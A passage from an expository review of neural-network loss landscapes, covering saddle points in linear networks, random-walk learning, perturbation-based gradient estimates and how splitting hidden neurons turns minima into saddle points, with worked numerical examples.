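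If A does not have full rank, the proof takes two steps. After a suitable change of coordinates, at least one hidden neuron has output weights of zero, so its input weights can change without affecting the loss. The first step changes them slightly so that the neuron carries a useful signal, and the second lowers the loss by giving the neuron a small output weight. This resembles the neutral drift in Wagner's metabolisms, where neutral changes bring a search within reach of an improvement.

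The proof does not use probability, so it does not need Fisher's assumption that each direction is equally likely to curve up or down. It also does not need spare weights, because the result holds even with a single hidden neuron.

### Examples with four weights and with two

Suppose a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs is trained to reproduce its inputs, and the training examples are (√3, 0) and (0, 1). Here Σ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and tr Σ_yy is 4. The hidden neuron can carry the first input, for a loss of 4 − 3 = 1, or the second, for a loss of 4 − 1 = 3. If it carries neither, the loss is 4. The gradient is zero only at points where the loss is 1, 3 or 4.

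At the saddle point with loss 3, the input weights and the output weights can both be (0, 1). Turning both pairs towards the first axis by an angle θ changes each to (sin θ, cos θ) and gives a loss of 3 − 2 sin²θ. The loss falls throughout the turn, to 2.94 at 10°, 2.5 at 30° and 1 at 90°, which is the global minimum.

A search that changed only one weight at a time would never find this path, because changing any single weight by any amount from that setting raises the loss. The search would get stuck there as if at a minimum. Similarly, Conrad's double mutation brings no benefit until both parts are present. When a search changes all the weights at once, about 14% of its tiny random steps lower the loss.

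The smallest linear network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, so it has only two weights, a and b. If its single training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is (1 − ab)². At the origin, both slopes are zero and the loss is 1. The Hessian at the origin has zeros on its diagonal and −2 off it, which gives eigenvalues of 2 and −2. Changing both weights in the same direction, to 0.1 and 0.1, lowers the loss to 0.9801, while changing them in opposite directions, to 0.1 and −0.1, raises it to 1.0201. Changing only one weight leaves the loss at 1.

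### The minimum is a surface

The loss (1 − ab)² is zero wherever ab = 1, so its minima form a curve with two branches that extend to infinity. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all compute the same function. Every network that Baldi and Hornik studied has the same redundancy. For any invertible p × p matrix C, the weights AC and C⁻¹B produce the same output as A and B, because C and C⁻¹ cancel in the product. The theorem shows that the best function is unique, but infinitely many settings of the weights compute it.

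The network with ten inputs, three hidden neurons and ten outputs has 60 weights, and C contains nine free numbers, so the minimum is a nine-dimensional surface in a 60-dimensional space. Baldi and Hornik expected a trained network to end at a roughly random point on this surface, where the hidden neurons contribute fairly equally. They thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed that the best solution is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

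Moving along the surface does not change the loss, but it can change how sharply the loss curves around each point. At (1, 1), the loss (1 − ab)² has a largest curvature of 4, and raising b by 0.1 increases the loss from 0 to 0.01. At (10, 0.1), the largest curvature is about 200, and the same change to b increases the loss from 0 to 1. A random search with a fixed step size would therefore settle much more easily near (1, 1) than near (10, 0.1).

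In a linear network, the downhill direction at a saddle point comes from an unused eigenvector. The redundancy in the weights provides only flat directions by itself, so it is not why the network has no bad minima.

### Lower saddle points have fewer exits

Baldi and Hornik warned that their theorem did not guarantee successful training. Gradient descent could get stuck at a saddle point, and so could Newton's method, which uses the curvature as well as the slope. They thought this was unlikely in practice, because programs usually adjusted the weights after each example or every few examples, so their steps differed from the true gradient. But this variation doesn't help at the origin, where all the weights are zero. Changing any one layer there has no effect on the output, so the slope is zero for each example.

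In a follow-up paper, *Linear Learning* (1989), Baldi added that saddle points become harder to leave as the loss gets lower, because there are fewer directions of escape. In the network with four weights, the Hessian at the origin, where the loss is 4, has eigenvalues 6, 2, −2 and −6, and half of all tiny random steps lower the loss. At the saddle point with a loss of 3, the eigenvalues are about 10.3, 4, 0 and −2.3, so only one escape direction remains and the share of steps that lower the loss falls to 14%. Baldi did not know how much this mattered in practice and called for more simulations. He also speculated that a program could adjust its learning rate using the number and spacing of the saddle points it encountered early in training.

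### Plateaus followed by sudden drops

Simulated networks often seemed to make no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, explained this behaviour for linear networks by solving the equations of gradient descent. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a special set of starting weights, under which the network learns each relationship between inputs and outputs independently. A relationship of strength s then has its own pair of weights, a and b, which change according to

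τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the reciprocal of the learning rate. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so both change slowly when both are small. Near the saddle point at the origin, the network therefore learns almost nothing for a while. If a and b start equal, their product u = ab takes a time

t = (τ/2s) ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))]

to grow from u₀ to u₁.

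Suppose that a network has to learn two relationships, of strengths 3 and 1, and that both products start at one millionth. The stronger relationship reaches 99% of its strength after about 3.3τ. The weaker one is still below 0.001 then, and doesn't reach 0.01 until 4.6τ. Between these two times the remaining squared error, (3 − u)² for the stronger relationship plus (1 − u)² for the weaker one, stays between 0.98 and 1. From about 5.8τ to 8τ, the weaker product grows from 0.1 to 0.9 and the error falls from 0.81 to 0.01. During the plateau, the network passes close to a saddle point where it has learned only the stronger relationship.

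These formulas closely matched simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights. They also approximated reasonably well a network of tanh neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs, on the same task. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the agreement with the non-linear network probably depended on the task.

Researchers now call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning, and it is common but not universal. Wendin and Altafini (2025) survey the theory in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* and show that a linear network may learn a weaker relationship before a stronger one if the two start at different strengths. If the weights start far from the origin, the network learns all the relationships at the same time, and usually faster. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that mathematicians have proved the pattern only for linear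 networks and for some two-layer non-linear ones with particular training data. Whether it holds throughout the training of deeper networks is an open problem.

The randomness from training on small batches of examples does not seem to shorten the plateaus. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled this noise mathematically and tested the results on simulated networks. In a network with six layers of weights, noisy gradients produced the same sequence of plateaus and drops as exact ones, but each relationship took longer to learn. The noise along each relationship's direction peaked shortly before the network had fully learned it, then died away. Because this noise depends on the current weights, the result does not apply to a random search that sets its own step size.

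### Deeper networks and saddle points without negative curvature

Baldi and Hornik also stated, without proof, that the main features of the landscape were the same with several hidden layers. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi sketched an argument for this. Multiplying together all the matrices on each side of the narrowest layer turns the deep network into a network with one hidden layer that can compute exactly the same functions. He concluded that the deep network could not have local minima that the one-hidden-layer network lacked.

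Kenji Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, showed that this argument was incomplete, because two networks that can compute the same functions may have different landscapes. In his counterexample, several connections share one weight w and others have a fixed weight of 1, so the network multiplies its input by 2w² + w³. This factor can take any value, just as a single weight can. For input 1 and target −1, a single weight v gives the loss (1 + v)², which is a simple bowl. The shared weight gives the loss (1 + 2w² + w³)², which has a bad local minimum at w = 0, where the loss is 1, although it reaches zero near w = −2.21.

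Kawaguchi proved that the 1989 conclusion holds for ordinary linear networks, which do not share or fix their weights in this way. At any depth, every local minimum of the squared loss is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle point. His assumptions were similar to Baldi and Hornik's, though he also allowed hidden layers of any width and fewer outputs than inputs. Baldi and Lu warn that even linear networks may have local minima that are not global if some connections are missing or have fixed weights.

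The proof is harder for deep networks because curvature does not always distinguish their saddle points from minima. Kawaguchi got around this by using the fact that if a point is a local minimum, any point of equal loss close enough to it is also a local minimum. Where curvature could not classify a critical point, he showed how to make tiny changes to the weights that keep the loss the same but restore the matrices to full rank. Curvature then shows that the new point is either a global minimum or not a minimum, so the same is true of the original point.

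His results also show exactly when depth makes a difference. With one hidden layer, every saddle point is strict. With two or more hidden layers, there are also non-strict saddle points, where no direction has negative curvature. The smallest example is a chain of three weights with the loss

(1 − abc)² = 1 − 2abc + a²b²c².

At the origin the whole Hessian is zero, but the origin is still a saddle point, because the loss falls when abc is positive and rises when it is negative. The other points on the axes are also critical points, but they are strict saddles. At (0, 0, c), for example, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2c, −2c and 0. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) shows that, in general, if the inputs and targets are correlated, the origin is a strict saddle with two weight matrices and a non-strict one with three or more.

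Half of all small random steps from the origin lower the loss (1 − abc)², the same share as for (1 − ab)², but they lower it much less. Setting all the weights to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0002 with two weights and by only about 0.000002 with three. In a random search, even slight noise in the measured loss might hide an improvement that small.

Gradient descent also slows down sharply. Weights that all start at 0.01 take about 4τ to reach 0.5 in the chain of two and about 98τ in the chain of three. If they start at 0.001, they take about 6.4τ and 998τ. Starting ten times closer to the saddle point therefore adds a little over 2τ with two weights but makes the escape about ten times longer with three. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites a proof that the training time of such chains can grow exponentially with their depth.

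Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, worked out which saddle points are strict in a linear network of any depth. A saddle point that uses r directions is always strict if they are not the r with the largest eigenvalues, because a swap like Baldi and Hornik's gives a direction of negative curvature. If they are the r largest, whether it is strict depends on the ranks of the matrices. It is non-strict if, for example, at least three of the weight matrices have rank exactly r. Non-strict saddle points therefore occur only where the network has already found the best solution possible with r directions and must use another to reduce the loss further.

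To see whether the difference mattered in practice, they trained linear networks with five layers of weights using Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. They started each run near a saddle point, about 10% as far from it as it was from the origin. Adam soon escaped from the strict saddle points, but it often spent many passes through the data on the plateau around a non-strict one. Someone who stopped the run there could not have distinguished the plateau from a global minimum.

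Linear networks of every width lack bad minima, but extra width can help them avoid these plateaus. Achour and colleagues reinterpret an earlier proof that gradient descent trains a deep linear network in a reasonable time if its layers are wide enough and it starts from random weights of a standard size. They show that such a run never meets a non-strict saddle point. Saxe and colleagues had found that the choice of starting weights could have a similar effect. When they trained linear networks with up to 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, the number of steps hardly depended on the depth if each weight matrix started as a random rotation. In both cases, gradient descent trains quickly because it starts well away from the flat region around the origin.

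### What linearity leaves out

No linear network can compute the exclusive-or function, however many layers it has, so these results do not cover the tasks for which researchers introduced hidden neurons. They were also proved only for the squared loss. Wendin and Altafini note that the absence of bad minima extends to any smooth convex loss, but only if the network has no bottleneck.

Kawaguchi pointed out that any bad minimum in a non-linear network must be caused by its non-linear neurons, since the corresponding linear network has none. He extended his theorem to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, but he had to assume that each path through the network switches on and off at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over this randomness gives a linear network. In a real ReLU network, the inputs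 and weights determine which neurons are on, and researchers have since proved that such networks can have bad minima.

Saxe and colleagues expected their solutions to describe some non-linear networks early in training, because a tanh neuron is nearly linear when its weights are small. They expected the solutions to become inaccurate as the weights grew. ReLUs are not linear near zero, so small weights do not make them nearly linear. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs learning a linear function. If the neurons were linear, every saddle point of this network would be strict. ReLUs introduce a continuum of non-strict saddle points even though the function to be learned is still linear, and in one example gradient descent ended at one of them.

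## 1989 to 1993: Random-walk learning and its answer to the objection

In 1989, the year Baldi and Hornik published their theorem for linear networks, Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, and Russell Anderson reported that a random search could train non-linear networks to compute exclusive-or and harder functions. Anderson, by then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reviewed the work in 1993 and cited both the theorem and Conrad's bypass to explain why local minima were less of an obstacle than people expected.

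### The chemotaxis algorithm

Bremermann and Anderson's method is a local random search that repeats any change that works. Anderson, in *Biased Random-Walk Learning*, gives the steps:

1. Start from an arbitrary setting of the weights and measure the loss.
2. Draw a random number for every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and multiply all the numbers by a step size h. This is the proposed change.
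3. Add the change to the weights and measure the loss again.
4. If the loss is lower, keep the new weights and add the same change again. Continue until the loss stops falling.
5. If the loss is not lower, return to the last good weights and draw a new change.

Suppose the loss is x² + y², the weights are (3, 4), and the first random change drawn is to subtract 1 from x and 0.5 from y. Applying this change four times lowers the loss from 25 to 16.25, 10, 6.25 and then 5. A fifth time would raise it to 6.25, so the search stays at (−1, 2) and draws a new change.

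Chemotaxis is the movement of an organism in response to a chemical. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State* describes how the bacterium *E. coli* moves towards higher concentrations of an attractive chemical by a biased random walk. It swims forward in a run, then tumbles and starts a new run in a different direction. If the concentration is rising, the run tends to last longer. In the algorithm, the random change corresponds to the direction of a run, and a falling loss corresponds to a rising concentration. However, a bacterium cannot undo a bad run, and it has only three dimensions to search.

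Around 1970, Lewey Gilstrap and other engineers at a company called Adaptronics had applied a similar method, an "accelerated, guided random search", to neural networks. Their search doubled the step after each success and tried the reverse step after a failure. On a slope, reversing a small step nearly always works, because if one direction leads up, its opposite leads down. At a saddle point, reversing gains nothing, because the loss curves the same way in both directions along a line. For example, if a step from the origin raises x² − y², so does its reverse. According to Anderson, the group published only simple examples and never tried the exclusive-or.

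### A learning rule for the brain

Anderson's main interest was in how brains learn. Experiments had confirmed only one learning rule, Hebb's, under which a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly excites another. It works for simple associations, but on tasks that depend on many inputs together, strengthening a local correlation often makes the overall result worse. Back-propagation can learn such tasks, but Anderson did not think a brain could carry it out. He wanted a rule with a mechanism that fitted the experimental data, that needed no more special wiring than genes could specify, and that experimenters could observe. He judged that a random walk met all three requirements and back-propagation met none.

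A random walk needs random variation at each synapse (a connection between neurons), some part of the brain that can judge the result, and a signal that makes all the synapses keep or discard their latest changes. No synapse needs information about its own contribution to the error. Anderson pointed out that judging a performance is usually easier than improving it. Throwing a ball accurately takes precise timing of many muscles, but the visual system can easily see how far the ball landed from the target.

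His evidence for these components was suggestive. He described an experiment in which Glanzman, Kandel and Schacher grew sensory and motor neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia* together in a dish. In untreated cultures, changes at the junctions between the neurons were spread evenly around zero on a rating scale. After 24 hours of repeated serotonin treatment, they were strongly biased towards growth. Anderson suggested that serotonin might fix successful changes in place, but he acknowledged that the experiment could not distinguish this from serotonin simply stimulating growth. He also conceded that recordings from a few neurons cannot verify a rule that depends on the performance of the whole network, which is in tension with his own requirement that the rule be observable.

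He proposed that the random walk tunes circuits that already have a rough organisation. Training a randomly connected mass of neurons to perform complex control tasks was "evidently a hopeless endeavour", he wrote. This existing organisation limits what the biology can show about the local-minimum question, because a search that starts near a good solution has less of the landscape to cross.

### The parity tests

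The main test was the parity problem, which generalises the exclusive-or. The network receives N inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Flipping any single input reverses the right answer, so no input is informative by itself. The networks had one hidden layer of 2N + 1 neurons and trained on all 2ᴺ input patterns until every output was within 10% of its target. Anderson compared the average training times with published averages for back-propagation. An epoch is one pass through all the patterns. Each epoch of back-propagation takes about twice as much computation as one of random-walk learning, and the last column adjusts for this. The weight counts include a bias for every neuron.

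| Inputs | Weights | Epochs, chemotaxis | Epochs, back-propagation | Computation, relative to back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 113 | 25 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 36 | 251 | 33 | 3.8 times |
| 4 | 55 | 962 | 75 | 6.4 times |
| 5 | 78 | 1,259 | 130 | 4.8 times |
| 6 | 105 | 4,169 | 310 | 6.7 times |
| 7 | 136 | 5,789 | 800 | 3.6 times |

The random search was always slower than back-propagation, but by less than a factor of seven, even though the back-propagation runs used the best settings for their adjustable parameters and Bremermann and Anderson had not tuned theirs. This answered the widespread belief that a random walk could not train a network to compute such functions. Anderson also listed successful applications to classifying seismic signals, controlling industrial processes and balancing a pole on a moving cart. On the pole-balancing task, Styer and Vemuri found that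 chemotaxis did as well as or better than a more complicated method designed for learning from rewards.

The table is less informative about local minima because it gives average training times and does not count runs that got stuck. It also does not vary the number of spare weights. A network with N hidden neurons is enough for N-input parity, so the seven-input task needs only 64 weights, and the network had 136. Training networks of both sizes from many random starts would have shown whether the extra weights removed traps.

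### Anderson's reply to the local-minimum objection

Anderson listed five reasons why researchers had neglected random-walk learning. The first was that random walks were known to get trapped in local minima on conventional optimization problems. He replied that this was less of a problem for neural networks than one might expect. A local minimum of a small network, he wrote, "often becomes a multi-dimensional saddle point in higher dimensions". He attributed this to networks usually having many more weights than their tasks require, and cited Baldi and Hornik, a 1992 paper by Yu, and a paper by Conrad and Werner Ebeling.

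Anderson then suggested that a biased random walk is a rudimentary genetic algorithm in which the environment selects between the current weights and mutated ones at each step. He credited Conrad and Ebeling with showing that saddle points, not isolated peaks, dominate high-dimensional fitness landscapes, and he mentioned the extradimensional bypass by name. He also thanked Conrad for encouragement and comments and cited Conrad's work on evolving neural networks.

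Anderson replied that extra dimensions "often" turn local minima into saddle points. He allowed that some networks do have local minima, and he offered no theorem or measurement of his own on the point. Where minima do exist, he argued, there is no reason to expect a random walk to be more prone to them than back-propagation. That is a fair answer to anyone who accepts back-propagation but rejects random search only because of local minima. The web forum post *Random walk learning* later overstated the reply, taking it to show that people already knew in 1993 that enough dimensions turn local minima into saddle points.

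The works he cited only partly support the stronger claim. Baldi and Hornik studied linear networks, which have no bad minima at any width, so their result does not show that a minimum of a small network becomes a saddle point in a larger one. Conrad's argument does concern added dimensions, but in organisms, and he believed that only certain kinds of redundancy would help. Neither work covers networks of non-linear neurons, the only kind that can learn parity. For those networks, the claim rested on a plausible analogy and the fact that small ones had trained successfully.

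### From a way down to finding it

Even if every trap in the parity networks had become a saddle point, a random search would still have had to escape, and the works Anderson cited do not estimate how long that takes. If the seven-input network, with its 136 weights, sat exactly at a saddle point where the loss curved down in one direction and up in the other 135, all equally sharply, then by direct calculation only about one small random change in 2 × 10²¹ would lower the loss. The search took 5,789 epochs on average, so it cannot have depended on escaping a saddle point like this. It may have met only saddle points with many downward directions, or ones where most directions are nearly flat, or no saddle points at all.

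Anderson's reply, which replaces local minima with saddle points, also weakens the comparison with back-propagation. Both methods stop at a local minimum. Near a saddle point, however, the gradient already has a component along the escape direction, and that component grows as the weights move away, while a random search has to draw a weight change that lowers the loss.

He did address efficiency, but in three dimensions. He cited a 1974 result of Bremermann's that, on a loss that rises equally in all directions from its minimum, the path of the chemotaxis algorithm is on average only 39% longer than the direct route. That figure cannot be applied to networks. On such a loss, a run that stops at the lowest point on its line removes a fraction cos²θ of the loss, where θ is the angle between the line and the direct route to the minimum. For a random line in d dimensions, this fraction averages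 1/d. Reducing the loss to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 8 runs with three weights and about 620 with 136.

Engineers had already measured this kind of growth. *Adaptive step size random search* (Schumer and Steiglitz, 1968) proposed a search that adjusts its own step size and reported that random search beat other methods when the number of dimensions was high enough. *An evaluation of adaptive step-size random search* (White and Day, 1971) tested such a method on a quadratic function and found that the number of loss measurements grew in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number grew at the same rate for the Fletcher–Powell method, a standard technique that uses gradients, but that method needed fewer measurements. Growth in proportion to the number of weights is manageable for the toy networks of 1989 but becomes a serious problem with millions of weights. Even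 so, it requires far fewer measurements than leaving the narrow saddle point described above.

### Weight perturbation

Other researchers in these years also trained networks by changing the weights and measuring the loss, but they used the measurements to estimate the gradient. One motive was that an analog chip running a network can easily measure its output, whereas back-propagation needs extra circuits to send signals backwards.

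Jabri and Flower (1992), in *Weight Perturbation*, changed one weight at a time by a small amount. The change in the loss divided by the change in the weight approximates the slope for that weight. After measuring every slope, the method takes an ordinary gradient step. On a network that classified heart signals, with 21 inputs, ten hidden neurons and five outputs, weight perturbation and back-propagation both classified 91% of 2,600 test patterns correctly. The network has 275 weights, so each gradient takes 276 loss measurements. Jabri and Flower also trained a network with only nine weights and two hidden neurons, none of them spare, on exclusive-or. It learned all four patterns in 145 iterations, as back-propagation did. This one success does not show that the small network has no local minima that could trap training, but it is a reason not to treat successful training in itself as evidence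 that extra dimensions help.

James Spall of Johns Hopkins University removed the need to nudge the weights separately. Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, proposed changing all of them at once, and Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, explains the method for a general reader. It draws a random vector Δ, measures the loss at w + cΔ and at w − cΔ, where w is the current setting and c is small, and estimates the slope for weight i as

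[L(w + cΔ) − L(w − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ).

Spall's method takes two measurements of the loss per step, however many weights there are. Each estimate is very noisy because the change in the loss reflects all the weights together, but the errors average out over many steps. Spall reported that, under fairly general conditions, the method is as accurate as one that measures every slope separately for the same number of steps.

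A closely related method comes from Cauwenberghs, in *A Fast Stochastic Error-Descent Algorithm for Supervised Learning and Optimization*. He calculated that, for a network of P weights, perturbing all the weights at once is at best √P times slower than gradient descent, while perturbing them one at a time is P times slower. His estimate assumes that only the length of a step limits the learning rate. On a bowl that curves equally in every direction, the sideways part of each step also adds to the loss, and the slowdown is about P, in line with White and Day's measurements. Cauwenberghs stated that his method converges to local minima just as gradient descent does.

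Accept-if-better search and gradient estimation also behave differently around saddle points. Exactly at the saddle point of x² − y², Spall's two measurements are always equal, so the estimated slope is zero and the weights don't move. An accept-if-better search keeps the first step that lowers the loss. Slightly away from a saddle point, gradient estimation can do better. For example, the loss 3x² − y² is −0.0001 at x = 0, y = 0.01. Adding 0.1 to both weights gives a loss of 0.0179, and subtracting 0.1 from both gives 0.0219. An accept-if-better search rejects both trials because their losses are higher than the current one. Spall's formula uses the difference between the two losses and gives a slope of −0.02 for y, which is correct. It also gives −0.02 for x, where the true slope is zero, but this error is as likely to be positive as negative on the next draw.

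## Since 2000: How extra neurons turn minima into saddle points

Anderson claimed that extra weights often turn local minima into saddle points. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari, of the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan, found a mechanism for this that works for non-linear neurons. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999; published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2000), they proved that every critical point of a network reappears as a line of critical points in a network with one more hidden neuron. A local minimum of the smaller network may become a saddle point in this way, but only under a condition that sometimes fails.

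### Splitting one neuron into two

Neuron splitting replaces a hidden neuron with two copies that have its original input weights. One copy gets a fraction γ of the original output weight and the other gets the remaining 1 − γ. Fukumizu and Amari trained a network with one input, one hidden neuron and no biases on 100 examples. The neuron applied the logistic function φ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its best input and output weights were 0.475 and 0.984, so an input of 2 gives 0.984 × φ(0.95) = 0.7096. If the neuron is split with γ = 0.25, the copies have output weights of 0.246 and 0.738. They contribute 0.1774 and 0.5322, which add up to 0.7096. The output stays the same for every input and every γ, including values of γ outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, γ = 1.5 gives output weights of 1.476 and −0.492.

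The gradient also stays at zero. The slope for an output weight depends on its neuron's activity and the network's errors. Both copies are as active as the original and the errors are unchanged, so both slopes are still zero. The slope for an input weight includes the neuron's output weight as a factor, so the copies' slopes are γ and 1 − γ times the original slope of zero. The slopes for all the other weights don't change. Since γ can be any number, one critical point becomes a line of critical points with the same loss.

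### Pulling the copies apart

The two copies act as one neuron only while their input weights agree. Suppose that the input weights move apart by a small distance d, while their average, weighted by γ and 1 − γ, stays at the original value u. If the original output weight was a, the pair now contributes approximately

aφ(ux) + ½γ(1 − γ) a φ″(ux) d²x²

to the output for an input x. The second term is new. The second derivative φ″ measures how sharply φ bends, so the pair can add a bend that one neuron could not produce. If that bend corrects some of the network's remaining errors, the loss falls. For a squared error with the usual factor of ½, summed over the examples, the loss changes by about

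½γ(1 − γ)A d², where A = a Σ (f − y) φ″(ux) x²

and f − y is the network's error on an example.

In Fukumizu and Amari's example, A is 1.910. If the copies share the output weight equally and their input weights move 0.01 apart, the loss rises by about 0.00002. If γ = 1.5 and the input weights move to 0.470 and 0.460, the loss falls by about 0.00007. The line therefore consists of local minima between γ = 0 and γ = 1 and saddle points everywhere else.

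Fukumizu and Amari checked this by measuring the loss at a million random points around the equal split, with a typical distance of 0.001 in each of the four weights. Every point had a higher loss. A local random search that started there and took steps of that size would have rejected a million changes in a row. The minimum was still a bad one, because two neurons can exactly compute 2φ(x) − φ(4x), the function that generated the examples before slight noise was added.

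If the neuron has several input weights, the copies can move apart in many directions, and A becomes a matrix with one row and one column per input weight. The signs of its eigenvalues determine the type of each point on the line.

| Eigenvalues of A | γ between 0 and 1 | γ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minimum | Saddle point |
| All negative | Saddle point | Local minimum |
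| Some of each | Saddle point | Saddle point |

The points at γ = 0 and γ = 1 are saddle points in all three cases. The theorem assumes that the smaller network's loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. A split neuron can add as many escape directions as it has input weights. In a network with a single input and no bias, A is a single number, so the line always keeps some local minima. With more input weights, A has more eigenvalues, so there are more ways for their signs to differ. Fukumizu and Amari often found mixed signs in networks with two inputs, but for some sets of training data and starting weights, all the eigenvalues had the same sign.

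Because the errors f − y appear in A, the escape direction becomes flatter as the smaller network's fit improves. When the fit is perfect, A is zero and every point on the line is a global minimum.

### Several outputs, deeper layers and ReLUs

A network with several outputs usually escapes more easily. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) extended the theorems to this case and to splitting a neuron into more than two copies. With one output, the zero gradient at the smaller network's minimum makes a certain sum of errors zero for each input weight. With two outputs, the sums for the two outputs only need to cancel, for example at 3 and −3. The copies can then specialise. One copy shifts its output weights towards the first output while its input weights move one way, and the other copy does the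 reverse.

In the Hessian, this joint movement appears as a block with the pattern

[0 f; f g],

where f comes from the uncancelled sums and g from the bending term. In the simplest case f and g are single numbers. The determinant is −f², so one eigenvalue is negative unless f is zero. With f = 1 and g = 5, the eigenvalues are about 5.19 and −0.19. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that if g is a matrix with eigenvalues of only one sign, any non-zero f makes every point on the line a saddle point, except possibly those that leave one copy with an output weight of zero.

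Neurons in the earlier layers of a deep network are similar, because each one feeds several neurons in the next layer. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, worked out when splitting these neurons creates local minima and found that it rarely does. In deeper layers, splitting more often leads to saddle points.

ReLUs behave differently because they bend only at the point where they switch on. If no training example lies at that point, two slightly separated copies of a ReLU still act on the training data like a single neuron. In a network with one output, splitting a neuron at a local minimum therefore leaves the network at a local minimum. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that with several outputs there can still be a direction that lowers the loss. They also proved that a wider ReLU network keeps every minimum of a narrower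 one if the extra neurons are switched off for all the training examples. Small changes to those neurons do not change the loss, so a search gets no information about how to make them useful.

### Stable stretches and plateaus

A search can escape the stretches of local minima on a line by moving along the line, which doesn't raise the loss. Petzka and Sminchisescu give the example x²(1 − y²), where every point on the y axis between −1 and 1 is a local minimum with height 0. A search that moves along the axis to y = 1.1 and then takes a step of 0.1 in x reaches a height of −0.0021. But an accept-if-better search would reject the level steps along the axis.

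Noise can move a search along the stretch. Fukumizu and Amari started a network of three tanh neurons near one of these minima and updated the weights after each example. The error barely fell for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply. They explained that updates for individual examples push the weights back and forth along the stretch until the weights happen to pass its end. Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that some sigmoid networks have such minima even when one layer has as many neurons as there are training examples.

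Learning can also stall when no neuron has been split. David Saad and Sara Solla analysed such plateaus in *On-line learning in soft committee machines* (1995). They arise while the hidden neurons behave alike, before each takes on a separate part of the task. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues gave a general reason for this in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), proving that two neurons with identical weights change identically under gradient descent in very small steps, so they can never separate. Neurons that differ slightly can separate, but the difference may grow slowly at first, much as small weights do near the origin of a linear network. In *Natural Gradient Descent is not Affected by the Correlation*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that the plateaus lengthened as the weight vectors of the hidden neurons became more correlated. The plateaus vanished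 in the limit of small steps under natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output.

A random search moves identical neurons apart because it changes each one separately. The downhill direction from the saddle point can still be hard to detect, because the loss falls with the square of the distance between the neurons, so moving them a tenth as far apart gives a hundredth of the improvement.

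Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often training ends on a stable stretch. They trained networks with one to five hidden neurons, two inputs and no biases until they converged. Between 10% and 30% of the runs, depending on network size, ended on a stable stretch with duplicated neurons. Adding biases removed almost all the stable stretches.

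They also found channels beside the lines of saddle points, where the loss falls extremely slowly as two neurons' input weights become ever more similar and their output weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. For example, 100φ(1.01x) − 99φ(x) is nearly equal to φ(x) + xφ′(x), which no single neuron computes. Gradient descent often ended up in these channels, and they looked like flat minima unless inspected carefully. Some of the downhill paths that extra neurons create are therefore too gradual to be of much use.

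### Counting the inherited saddle points

A network inherits critical points from every narrower network, so their number grows rapidly with width. It also gains global minima, because surplus neurons can split another neuron's contribution or contribute nothing. Şimşek and colleagues counted both for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that reaching zero loss takes at least r* hidden neurons, and that with exactly r* only one setting of the weights does so, apart from reordering the neurons.

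A critical point of a network with r neurons produces several flat families of critical points in a network with m neurons. Each family assigns the m neurons to the r originals so that every original has at least one copy. The number of assignments is

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)ʳ⁻ⁱ C(r, i) iᵐ, for i from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. For three neurons and two originals there are 2³ = 8 assignments, but two of them leave one original without a copy, so G(2, 3) = 6.

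The global minima have more families because their surplus neurons can also be idle. An idle neuron has an output weight of zero, or shares its input weights with other idle neurons whose output weights cancel its own. Its input weights can take any value. At a point with positive loss, the loss usually has a slope if an idle neuron has arbitrary input weights, because changing that neuron's output weight would change the loss. At zero loss, the slope is zero whatever the input weights are. With two necessary neurons and three available ones, there are three choices of idle neuron and two ways to arrange the others. This adds 3 × 2 = 6 families to the other 6, so there are 12 families of global minima in total.

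The next table applies the formulas to a task that needs ten neurons, assuming that each narrower width contributes one critical point. Şimşek and colleagues made the same assumption when they plotted a task that needs 30.

| Hidden neurons | Inherited families above zero loss | Families of global minima | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.6 million | 3.6 million | 27 |
| 11 | 1.38 billion | 0.24 billion | 5.8 |
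| 12 | 18.8 billion | 9.1 billion | 2.1 |
| 13 | 244 billion | 259 billion | 0.94 |

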